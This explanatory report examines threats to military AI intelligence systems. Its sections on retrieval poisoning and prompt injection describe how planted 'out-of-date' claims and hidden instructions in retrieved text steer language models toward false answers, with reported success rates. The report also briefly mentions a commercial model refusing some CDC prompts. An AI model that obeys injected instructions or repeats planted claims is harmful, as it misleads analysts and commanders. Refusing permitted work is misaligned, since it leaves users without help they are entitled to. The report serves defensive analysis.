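The best-documented interference is around the Strait of Hormuz. Windward, a company that sells maritime tracking, counted an average of 972 affected ships a day between 15 and 18 June 2025, with a peak of 1,155. Some ships in the strait appeared to be on land in Iran. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in 24 hours, some of which appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 7 March the number had passed 1,650, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in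 a Week in the Middle East Gulf*. Windward has an interest in making AIS look unreliable because it sells a remedy for the problem, but official warnings are consistent with its findings. According to gCaptain, the EU's maritime security centre called navigation systems in the region "highly likely to be unreliable".

Much of this interference was probably not aimed at intelligence systems, but it makes the feed just as wrong as if it had been. Windward says the persistent jamming at Russia's oil ports is meant to deter drones, and the same motive is plausible in the Gulf.

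False positions also produce false events. Analysts look for ships that meet at sea, because crews use such meetings to transfer sanctioned oil or weapons. Windward reports that GPS spoofing created 3.35 million false ship-to-ship meetings after the war began. If spoofing makes 100 ships appear at the same airport, and software records a meeting for every pair, it records 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 meetings. Analysts could easily miss a real weapons transfer among them.

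Ships can also disappear from the feed. Fortune reports that Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas on 21 April 2026. Only 74 of them were transmitting, so a count based on AIS would have missed three quarters of the vessels. JMIC (2026), the naval information centre that advises merchant ships in the region, gave a similar warning about its own counts of traffic through the strait.

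An armed force with its own radar is much better placed to check AIS reports than a company that has only the AIS feed. Radar can show that there is no ship where a transponder reports one, and BIMCO tells crews to put radar and visual observation first. But a radar echo doesn't identify the ship. If twenty real tankers are in the area and several are broadcasting false identities, radar will detect all twenty but won't show which one is carrying missile parts.

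### Decoys and forged images

A wooden decoy launcher in a field gives a camera false information, as a spoofed signal does to a transponder. Its builders do not need to know anything about the detector, because they copy the object its owners are looking for. A full-size decoy does not depend on the fine detail that RAND's printed patterns lost at a distance, but each one requires timber, paint and a crew's time.

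Image generators can make a convincing satellite image, but a forger still has to get it into the system. Adding it to a military satellite's data link or a commercial supplier's feed would normally mean breaking in, while posting it on social media requires no such access. Forged images therefore mainly threaten the part of the system that collects from open sources, and analysts can often check them against a real image of the same place.

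That check works only if someone has the real image. The analyst Mark Ginsberg writes in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* that the US government has pressed satellite imagery companies to limit what they publish, and that several have complied. This matters more to allies and newspapers without their own satellites than to a force that has them.

### How retrieval chooses what the model reads

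When an analyst asks a language model a question, the software first has to pick a few documents from what may be millions. It does this by turning each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It treats the question in the same way and calculates a score for each text:

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

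Here $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ a stored text, $f_Q$ and $f_T$ the programs that produce the embeddings, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ a measure of how close two embeddings are. The software passes the question and the $k$ highest-scoring texts, often five, to the language model. The score measures only how closely a text matches the question, so a false report about the right yard scores as well as a true one.

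In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this to plant false answers. They reasoned that a planted text must rank among the top $k$ and must lead the model to the false answer once the model reads it. They added five short texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the system gave the planted answer to 97 percent of 100 questions. With a collection of 8.8 million web passages, it did so for 91 percent. A large collection gives little protection, because the ranking picks out the closest texts however many others there are.

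The experiment favored the attacker, though. The researchers planted five texts and the system passed five to the model, so about 96 percent of what the model read was false. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed only one planted text per question. Texts written by Zou and colleagues' method then worked between 52 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. A new kind of text, which presented the true answer as out of date, worked 84 to 98 percent of the time. This result is worrying for intelligence work because reports do go out of date, the newest one usually deserves the most weight, and a planted note that the launchers left the yard yesterday looks just like a real update.

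Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested five kinds of attack, each using a single planted document, on eight models. On GPT-5.5, the attacks succeeded 29 to 91 percent of the time. Documents claiming that the true answer was out of date were the most effective, at 69 to 91 percent. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. Zou and colleagues used the same measure and found that human judges mostly agreed with it, but those judges assessed replies from older models, which may have discussed conflicting sources less.

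Poisoning succeeds much less often when the collection contains more true material. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on a smaller commercial model and measured a success rate of 62 percent. For most questions, only one of the five texts retrieved from the original collection was correct. When they added more texts containing the correct answer, the rate fell to 11 percent, and with still more it fell to 3 percent. The out-of-date claim remained more effective, falling from 88 to 50 and then to 20 percent. Across all five of the most enriched collections, it still worked 12 to 44 percent of the time.

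Organising the documents differently does not remove the weakness. *KEPo* (2026) describes a successful attack on systems that store a collection as a network of linked facts.

In these tests the attacker knew the question in advance. An enemy cannot read classified queries, but it may be able to guess them closely enough. It can safely assume that someone will ask where its launchers are, and Zhurekbay and colleagues found that rewording the question before the search made little difference. Longer conversations offer more protection, because Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks worked less well when the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue.

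### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to plant text for machines to read is a set of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and grown to about 150 web domains, according to the AI Incident Database. The network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Hardly anyone reads it, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of its sites.

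Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, who study disinformation, inferred that the articles might be meant for chatbots. They called the practice "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Leaked documents from another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, make that motive more believable. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a plan for about 200,000 German web pages and for monthly edits intended partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents do not show that the plan worked.

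Researchers disagree about how much effect such material has. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that a third of the answers repeated them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of grooming in its own test. Two audits in 2026 reached different figures again. The British think tank Demos examined claims by an EU-sanctioned Russian foundation, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used subjects that mainstream news had barely covered.

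| Audit | What it tested | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33 percent |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Four chatbots, 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked stories | 5 percent |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models, 3,000 answers | About 17 percent; another 31 percent used the claims without naming their origin |
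| GDI, October 2026 | Two models, 128 answers each, on subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70 and 71 percent |

The audits' findings are more consistent than they appear from these numbers. GDI looked for data voids, subjects on which a search finds little except the hostile sites, and its total includes contested claims as well as false ones. Alyukov and colleagues also attributed the few Kremlin-linked references they found to data voids. Both results fit the laboratory finding that planted text is most effective where there is little true text to compete with it.

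Publishing a large volume of material achieves less on its own. The German version of Pravda has published more than 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots named the network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries by the German broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The language of the question can also matter. In a test described in 24 Kanal's *Заставляют врать о войне*, 29 percent of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's answers in Russian backed Russian propaganda, while none of its answers in English or Ukrainian did.

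Intelligence questions often fall into data voids. Newspapers report at length on who started the war in Ukraine, but they may never mention a lorry yard in a remote province. If the only three texts about that yard come from an enemy, an analyst's question about it resembles GDI's test much more closely than the test by Alyukov and colleagues.

The same articles can also enter a model's training data. Ginsberg reports that researchers at the Atlantic Council found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. A model might then learn a false claim in training and retrieve the same claim in operation, and the two sources would appear to confirm each other.

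### Three reports from one source

A network that republishes the same claim at many addresses can make one source look like several. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain ship is carrying weapons parts. Reports that it is carrying them start to come in, and each report is ten times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. With $n$ independent reports, the odds are

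$$\frac{P(\text{parts})}{P(\text{no parts})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10^{n}$$

One report makes the odds 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. Two reports make the probability about 50 percent, and three make it about 91 percent. A commander might order another satellite pass at 9 percent but a boarding at 91 percent.

Now suppose that all three reports copy one planted post. The second and third add no evidence, because once the first existed they would have appeared whether or not the ship was carrying parts. The probability is therefore still about 9 percent, and an analyst who counts three sources overestimates it tenfold, even with correct arithmetic. If the analyst then learns that an enemy planted the post and would have published it regardless of the cargo, the post is no longer evidence and the probability returns to 1 percent.

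Retrieval makes this mistake easy. The similarity score does not depend on where a text came from, so all five texts given to the model can be copies of one claim. The model may then write that "several sources report" the cargo. People can make the same mistake for the same reason, and Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same references, such as Wikipedia. An analyst who checks the model's answer there may be reading the text the model learned it from. Separate sensors are much harder to fool this way, which is one reason to check reports against them.

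### Instructions hidden in collected text

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. A language model receives its user's request and the retrieved documents as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions inside a document. A web page might contain an instruction, perhaps in text too small for a person to notice, to leave one brigade out of the summary. If the model follows it, the summary reads normally, and the analyst sees no false statement to question.

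Zhurekbay and colleagues included instructions of this general kind among their planted documents, though these asked only for a particular wrong answer. The instructions worked 91 to 99 percent of the time on GPT-5.2, 53 to 57 percent on GPT-5.5 and 34 to 43 percent on DeepSeek-V4-flash. But the out-of-date claim worked almost as well on GPT-5.5 as on GPT-5.2. Developers seem to have had more success in teaching models to ignore hidden instructions than in teaching them to doubt plausible false claims.

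Filters show the same difference between injected instructions and planted claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to screen retrieved texts for attacks. It caught 95 percent of the injected instructions but only 10 percent of the planted claims, and in the test with planted claims it also wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless texts. This is probably because an order addressed to a machine looks out of place in an intelligence report, while a false statement about a launcher looks like a true one.

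Models vary in how often they follow hidden orders, so a test of last month's model is a poor guide to this month's. This matters for a force that replaces models quickly, as Hegseth wants the Pentagon to do. The figures also understate what an injection might do if the model can act as well as answer, because these experiments did not test hidden orders to send messages or change a database.

### Do the results carry over to military systems?

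The retrieval experiments all used public question sets, and the audits used commercial chatbots that search the open web. Ginsberg writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. Supporters of external connections can argue that a military system is much harder to mislead when staff have chosen and checked its sources.

An outsider would probably struggle to get false text into an archive of classified reports. The experiments that reported a 97 percent success rate began with the false texts already in the collections, so they did not test what would be the hardest step for an enemy. But Maven also takes in social media, and far more text each day than people could check. That part of the system has much in common with the open web.

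Curation also has a drawback, which the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues highlights. A small, carefully chosen collection contains fewer planted texts, but it may hold only one or two true ones about a given yard, so there is less to contradict a false report that gets through. Nobody has published a test on a collection like this, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Curation helps much less with sensor feeds. An armed force can vet the company that sells AIS data and confirm that the data arrived unaltered, but neither check detects spoofed positions that the ships themselves broadcast.

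Planted text can also reach a curated archive indirectly. A rushed analyst may base a paragraph of a classified report on a social media post that an enemy wrote. Once the report is in the archive, the software retrieves that paragraph along with everything else, and later readers can trace it back to the post only if the analyst recorded the source.

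## Breaking in through an interface, and the access controls against it

An attacker who has stolen a user's password can enter false data directly, without decoys or planted web pages, because the system accepts what that user enters. Attackers can also get in through permissions wider than a user needs, a flaw in the interface between two programs, or a supplier's or ally's connection. Access controls are fairly good at keeping out strangers and protecting secrets, but they are much less effective against false data that arrives through an approved channel.

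### Stolen logins in Ukraine

Delta is the Ukrainian armed forces' shared picture of the war, built from drone footage, satellite images and other sensor data. In August 2022 Russian attackers copied its login page and captured one user's details, a Delta developer told The Record (*Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*). They gained only limited access, but Russian propagandists used the episode to claim that Delta was insecure.

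In December attackers wrote to Delta's users from the hacked email account of a defence ministry employee and urged them to update their digital certificates. According to Security Affairs, the attached PDF imitated genuine digests from a police reconnaissance unit in Zaporizhzhia. Users who followed the instructions installed two programs that stole documents, emails and browsing data. The ministry said it had caught the attack at the preparation stage. The Record first reported that Delta had been breached, then corrected this to say hackers had only targeted it.

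Both attacks relied on deceiving users, and no one has reported that they exploited a flaw in Delta's code. The attackers seem to have wanted to read data, and there are no reports of false entries. But a stolen account gives the thief all its owner's permissions. If a scout can report a launcher, anyone who steals the scout's login can report one that is not there, under the scout's trusted name.

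Requiring a physical key as well as a password would make a copied password useless on its own. It helps less against malicious software on the user's computer, which can act once the user has logged in.

### Excessive permissions in an Army prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It uses AI to analyse and share battlefield data, for intelligence and other purposes. In an internal memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that no log recorded what they did. An attacker who stole any user's login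 would therefore have the same access.

Chiulli also objected to applications from other companies that the platform ran without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. Some of those may have been harmless, since a scanner's count does not show how many flaws an attacker could use. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

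Anduril, the defence company leading the work, said the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which could be true even if the other companies' applications had many. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities and that teams had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks.

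By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that the Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. This is a clear improvement on a system without logs, though the account comes from the Army. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) cites an Army evaluation from early 2026 that left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests. The Army has already committed to the design, choosing Anduril to lead the common data layer under a contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

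Programming interfaces are especially important when applications share a common data layer. A programming interface is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, such as a planning application's request for all vehicles in one grid square. An interface may leak secrets if it checks that the requester has logged in but not whether the requester is entitled to the record. It may also accept changes when its designers meant it only for reading, which lets an intruder corrupt the data every other application uses. With more than 40 applications drawing on the same data, the layer has to check each request itself rather than rely on the application to have done so.

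### What a supplier can do after delivery

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has produced unusually detailed public evidence about a supplier's power over a deployed model. In a March 2026 filing, government lawyers argued that the company could try to disable its model or alter its behaviour before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see or technically control it and has no "kill switch". According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

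In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote on 27 August that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its deployed technology. The government conceded this point, and also that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The national security version of Claude includes a monitor that scores users' requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change the model's behaviour. The limits on use were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

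The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. Lin did not believe officials feared sabotage, partly because they had kept negotiating for the model after calling the company a risk, and she set aside the designation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty armed forces face when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

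On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one, under a different statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the appeals court's covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions it disliked. The article suggests that merely being able to push software updates might now make a supplier a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department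 of War*.

The two rulings are compatible on the technical question. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model in the middle of a battle, but like any developer it decides how each version behaves before delivery. Lin's order mentions a mild example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem, and nothing in the record indicates that the agency suspected malice. The government's worry about built-in behaviour is still reasonable, because a refusal during an operation would be a problem for an officer whatever the supplier's motive. Removing one company does not remove this risk, because every other supplier also trains its model before delivery.

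Other suppliers may have access even though Anthropic does not. Tech Policy Press notes that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army. The many companies that maintain the system's components keep sending updates, and an attacker who steals a maintenance engineer's credentials may be able to change software in use. An armed force can make such accounts expire quickly and accept only digitally signed updates. A valid signature confirms that an update came from the supplier unaltered, but intruders in the supplier's network could have tampered with the update before it was signed.

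Allied connections have the same weakness. The force that runs the system cannot make an ally's staff careful about phishing, but it can limit what an ally's account can do.

### Permissions, and checking every request

The simplest control is to give each job a fixed set of rights. An imagery analyst, for instance, can view detections and correct labels, but only a few engineers can replace the model. Someone who steals the analyst's login cannot install a poisoned model or read files from unrelated operations. They can still do whatever the analyst could, including approving wrong detections that may enter the next round of training.

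Roles become too crude when two people in the same job may see different things. Permissions by attribute combine facts about the user, the data item and the circumstances. A rule for reading might be

$$\text{allow}(u,d,v) \iff \text{clearance}(u) \geq \text{class}(d)\;\wedge\;\text{nation}(u) \in \text{release}(d)\;\wedge\;v \in V$$

where $u$ is the user, $d$ the data item, $\text{class}(d)$ its classification, $\text{release}(d)$ the countries that may see it, $v$ the user's device and $V$ the set of approved devices. A Dutch analyst with a Secret clearance and an approved laptop can thus open a Secret detection marked for release to the Netherlands, but not the one beside it marked for American eyes only. Rules like this matter more when a force keeps its data together. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, the Army wants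 to gather data now scattered across separate stores, protect it and point people to it. Permissions by attribute would limit what a compromised ally could read there. But the rule tests each item separately, so it does not stop someone from piecing together a satellite's schedule from many permitted items. It also says nothing about whether the detection is correct.

Zero trust is a design that assumes an intruder is already inside the network, so the system checks the user, device and request each time, even if the request comes from inside. If someone had used a stolen Delta password on an unknown computer, a device check could have blocked the request. An intruder who broke into an office printer would still have to pass these checks to reach the target database, even if both were on the same network. But the checks would not stop an honest analyst from uploading a forged report from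 an approved laptop.

Frequent checks can also make a system hard to use. Soldiers using an early version of NGC2's tablet software had to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to let soldiers log in once while other checks ran in the background, according to Axios. But an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet may then be able to use it until someone reports the loss or the software detects it.

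The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September 2027 to put in place a basic version of zero trust, which DefenseScoop (2024) describes as a minimum set of 91 outcomes, across the department. Officials said in 2024 that they were on track. In September 2025 they were preparing to review dozens of detailed plans from defence organisations, according to Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025). Fiscal 2027 has begun, so less than a year remains before the deadline.

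SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* reports that a more advanced level adds 61 outcomes and is due in fiscal 2032. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, its cybersecurity chief, David McKeown, said the department might require that level for national security systems. These would normally include an AI targeting system on a classified network. So the department may have five more years to add the stronger protection to the systems that most need it.

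### Labels, guards and diodes

Attribute-based permissions work only if each item carries a reliable label. NATO's STANAG 4774 defines a common format for confidentiality labels, so one country's software can read another's labels. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind a label to its data item, and the binding can include a digital signature calculated from both. If someone changes "Secret" to "Unclassified", or moves the label to another file, the signature no longer matches and the receiving software can reject the item.

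A signed binding stops tampering after an item is labelled, but it doesn't help if a picture was already false by then. A confidentiality label doesn't help either, because it records who may see an item, not whether it is accurate. The same method could also bind provenance to an item, such as which sensor took a picture and which programs processed it. A force could then find every item from a suspect source, but provenance wouldn't expose a decoy photographed by a trusted satellite, because the record would be correct.

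A cross-domain guard inspects and filters data passing between networks of different classification. When a file leaves a classified network, the guard can check its label and search it for forbidden terms. When a file comes in, the guard can reject unexpected formats and known malicious code, or rebuild an image to remove anything hidden in the file's structure. Guards are good at finding files that break a rule, but they will pass a correctly formatted photograph of a launcher labelled "lorry" unless they can also judge what the photograph shows.

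A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error or stolen password can make data flow back through it. If the diode only lets data in, an intruder's program on the classified side cannot send documents out along that path. The program's operator cannot see what it has found and so cannot send it useful commands. Outsiders also cannot probe the model through the diode, because no answers return. But the diode still lets in poisoned training images along with clean ones.

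The diode also causes practical difficulties. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, and an ally cannot query the system. A force that wants to send detections to allies must build a separate outbound connection, usually through a guard, and that connection then needs most of the protection that the diode provided.

### Two rules that point in opposite directions

Computer scientists described this gap in the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the American research organisation MITRE, wrote down the rules of military secrecy in mathematical form. Give every process $s$ and every data item $o$ a secrecy level $L$, where a higher number means more secret. Then

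$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } L(s) \geq L(o), \qquad s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } L(s) \leq L(o)$$

The first rule keeps an unclassified program from reading secret files. The second keeps a secret program, or a spy's code hidden inside it, from copying secret data into an unclassified file. Together they let data flow from less secret to more secret places but never back, as a diode into a classified network does.

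Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, soon proposed a model for integrity, meaning protection against corruption. He gave each process and item an integrity level $I$, where a higher number means more trustworthy, and turned both inequalities round:

$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } I(s) \leq I(o), \qquad s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } I(s) \geq I(o)$$

A trusted process may not read less trusted data, which might mislead it, and a less trusted process may not write to trusted data, which it might corrupt. The two models set opposite rules for the most important outside connections of a secret and trusted targeting system.

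| Data flow | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| The targeting system reads a social media post | Permits | Forbids |
| A web-collection program adds images to the classified training set | Permits | Forbids |
| The targeting system writes a detection to a less secret, less trusted network | Forbids | Permits |
| The targeting system reads an equally secret, equally trusted sensor record | Permits | Permits |

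A network can therefore follow Bell-LaPadula fully and still be vulnerable to poisoning. The Pentagon's plan to run commercial language models on secret networks fits Bell-LaPadula's secrecy rules, because the models move up from a public company to a classified system. But under Biba's rules, a trusted process should not use them.

The two models need separate scales for secrecy and trust, because a secret report can be wrong where a public map is right. If a single scale treated secret data as trusted and public data as untrusted, a process could read an item only if $L(s) \geq L(o)$ and $L(s) \leq L(o)$, so the two levels would have to be equal. A Secret system could then read only Secret data. This full closure would cut it off from the commercial imagery, open sources and unclassified humanitarian notices that could correct its mistakes.

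Biba described a less drastic version in which a process may read anything, but its own integrity level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

$$I(s) \leftarrow \min\big(I(s),\, I(o)\big)$$

For AI systems this is probably the more useful rule. A language model trained on web pages would have the integrity level of a web page, even on a secret network. It could make suggestions to an analyst, but could not write to the target database or the no-strike list. Something more trusted would first have to check each suggestion and raise its integrity level, so the whole defence would depend on how good that check was. The Pentagon's requirement that humans select every target could serve as that check, provided they have evidence that did not come from the model.

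### Staging areas and logs

Engineers can make such checks in a staging area, a separate environment where new data, models and updates are first tested without affecting operations. Only approved items move on. Staging stops an update that crashes, sends data to an unknown address or labels every lorry as a launcher. It may not stop a backdoor, because the testers are unlikely to know the trigger. Staging also delays urgent updates. If attackers are already using a flaw, holding back the supplier's fix for a month could do more harm than installing it early.

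Logs let staff see what an account did and undo it, though they don't block an intruder. Suppose a force learns on Friday that someone stole an analyst's password on Monday. With good logs, staff can list every label the account corrected that week, remove the corrections and find out whether any model has trained on them. Without logs, which the early NGC2 prototype lacked, they would have to distrust the whole week's data or accept the risk of using it. An intruder who can edit the log can hide, so the system should send a copy to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes. A data diode suits that link.

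Software can also monitor the logs for unusual behaviour, as Delta's developers told The Record their system does. It could detect a scout's account suddenly downloading the whole map. A thief who used the account to file one false sighting a day would be much harder to detect if the scout normally filed one sighting a day.

### Intruders that do not get tired

Breaking into a well-divided network takes patience and skill, and armed forces have benefited from the shortage of people who have both. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far AI models can replace such people. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack across several computers and parts of a company network. The attack takes human experts many hours or longer.

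Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, no model had completed the institute's other simulation, which was of an industrial control system. By the institute's May 2026 update, Mythos Preview had completed both simulations, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

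The institute's tests measure the stage after a successful phishing message, when an intruder moves from one compromised computer towards something valuable. Narrow permissions and zero trust are meant to obstruct that stage. The institute gave the models instructions and a foothold in the network, so the tests do not show that the models could have got past the login page. The target was also not a classified military network.

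Three successes in ten may sound unreliable, but software can try again cheaply. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.3$ of success and defenders notice one failure in ten ($d = 0.1$), the attacker eventually succeeds 81 percent of the time. If they notice nine in ten, the figure drops to 32 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since intruders and defenders both learn from each failure, but the calculation shows why monitoring becomes more valuable when attempts take little effort. A persistent attacker will almost certainly break into a system without logs, where $d$ is close to zero.

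Defenders can use the same models. Over two weeks, the UK AI Security Institute had several of them search a test version of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. An armed force could do this before connecting a new supplier. It has the advantage that it can give its own model full access to the system's design, but it must find and repair the weaknesses before an attacker exploits one.

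### Duties in the defence authorisation acts

Congress has begun to write AI security into the annual acts that authorise US defence programmes. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, and standards for testing and monitoring, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Legis1 also lists data poisoning and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address.

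Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the companies that sell it AI. The framework must cover data poisoning, insider threats and supply chain weaknesses, and its requirements must take account of cost. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the Pentagon must then write the framework into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for contractors. This could matter more than the internal policy, because suppliers that failed to comply could lose contracts. But suppliers will not have to comply until the Pentagon has finished the framework and changed the rules, and in the meantime it is adding commercial models to classified networks.

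Proposals for fiscal 2027 go further on reporting. A draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A Senate bill, S.4656, covers poisoning and supply-chain compromises that affect AI provided to the Pentagon. Shared reports would help one command learn from another's stolen login or faulty update. The House draft also contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, so the people who receive those reports may have little time to act on them before the next model arrives.

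## Can data validation find the poison?

Access controls limit who may put data into a system, while data validation checks the data itself. Engineers can check where an item came from, whether it is plausible, whether it stands out among thousands of similar items, and how a model trained on it behaves. These checks reliably catch data altered on its way into the system, but several of them barely work against an attacker who has designed the poison to evade them.

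### Origin and integrity

The easiest check is to compare hashes, short codes that show whether a file has changed. In joint guidance from May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand advise anyone who publishes a list of web images to attach a hash to each one. Whoever downloads the images should discard any that no longer match their hashes. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and swaps the images. The check also rejects images that a website has only resized, so the developer loses some good ones.

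A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The agencies want the original data signed, and each later version signed by the person who changed it. They also recommend a database in which nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. A common way to build one is to calculate each entry's hash from the new record $r_n$ joined to the previous hash:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

If someone changes the label on an old picture, the hashes of that entry and every later entry change, so staff who keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere will notice. Under the guidance, engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abandon the run and audit the whole database.

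A camera can also sign a picture at the moment of capture, using a key stored in its hardware. Hershkovitz writes that such methods give firm guarantees of integrity that statistical checks cannot, but that they depend on a trustworthy source and work poorly with large volumes and live data. They also can't show whether the launcher in the picture is a wooden decoy. The agencies give the same warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits.

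Much of the open web has no such records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data not to use it for now. When a buyer takes a finished model rather than a dataset, the agencies want the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. But a developer who never found the poison can honestly sign the certificate, because it covers only known compromises.

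### Plausibility and agreement

Software can reject data that cannot be true. If a tanker reports two positions 60 nautical miles apart within half an hour, it would have had to travel at 120 knots, so at least one position is false. An attacker can avoid this check by shifting the reported position gradually. A shift of one nautical mile an hour changes the tanker's apparent speed by at most one knot, but after a day the ship appears 24 nautical miles from where it is.

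Similar checks work on pictures and text. The shadows in a picture should match the stated time of day, and a report should be readable. A check for readable text would probably have caught many of the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models, because they ended in random tokens, but it would not catch a fluent false report.

Engineers can also check labels against an independent source. If a photograph of a yard is labelled "lorry" but radar identified a launcher there that day, someone should look at the photograph before a model trains on it. Engineers can do this without knowing how the attack works, but they need a second record of the same place and time, which many training pictures lack.

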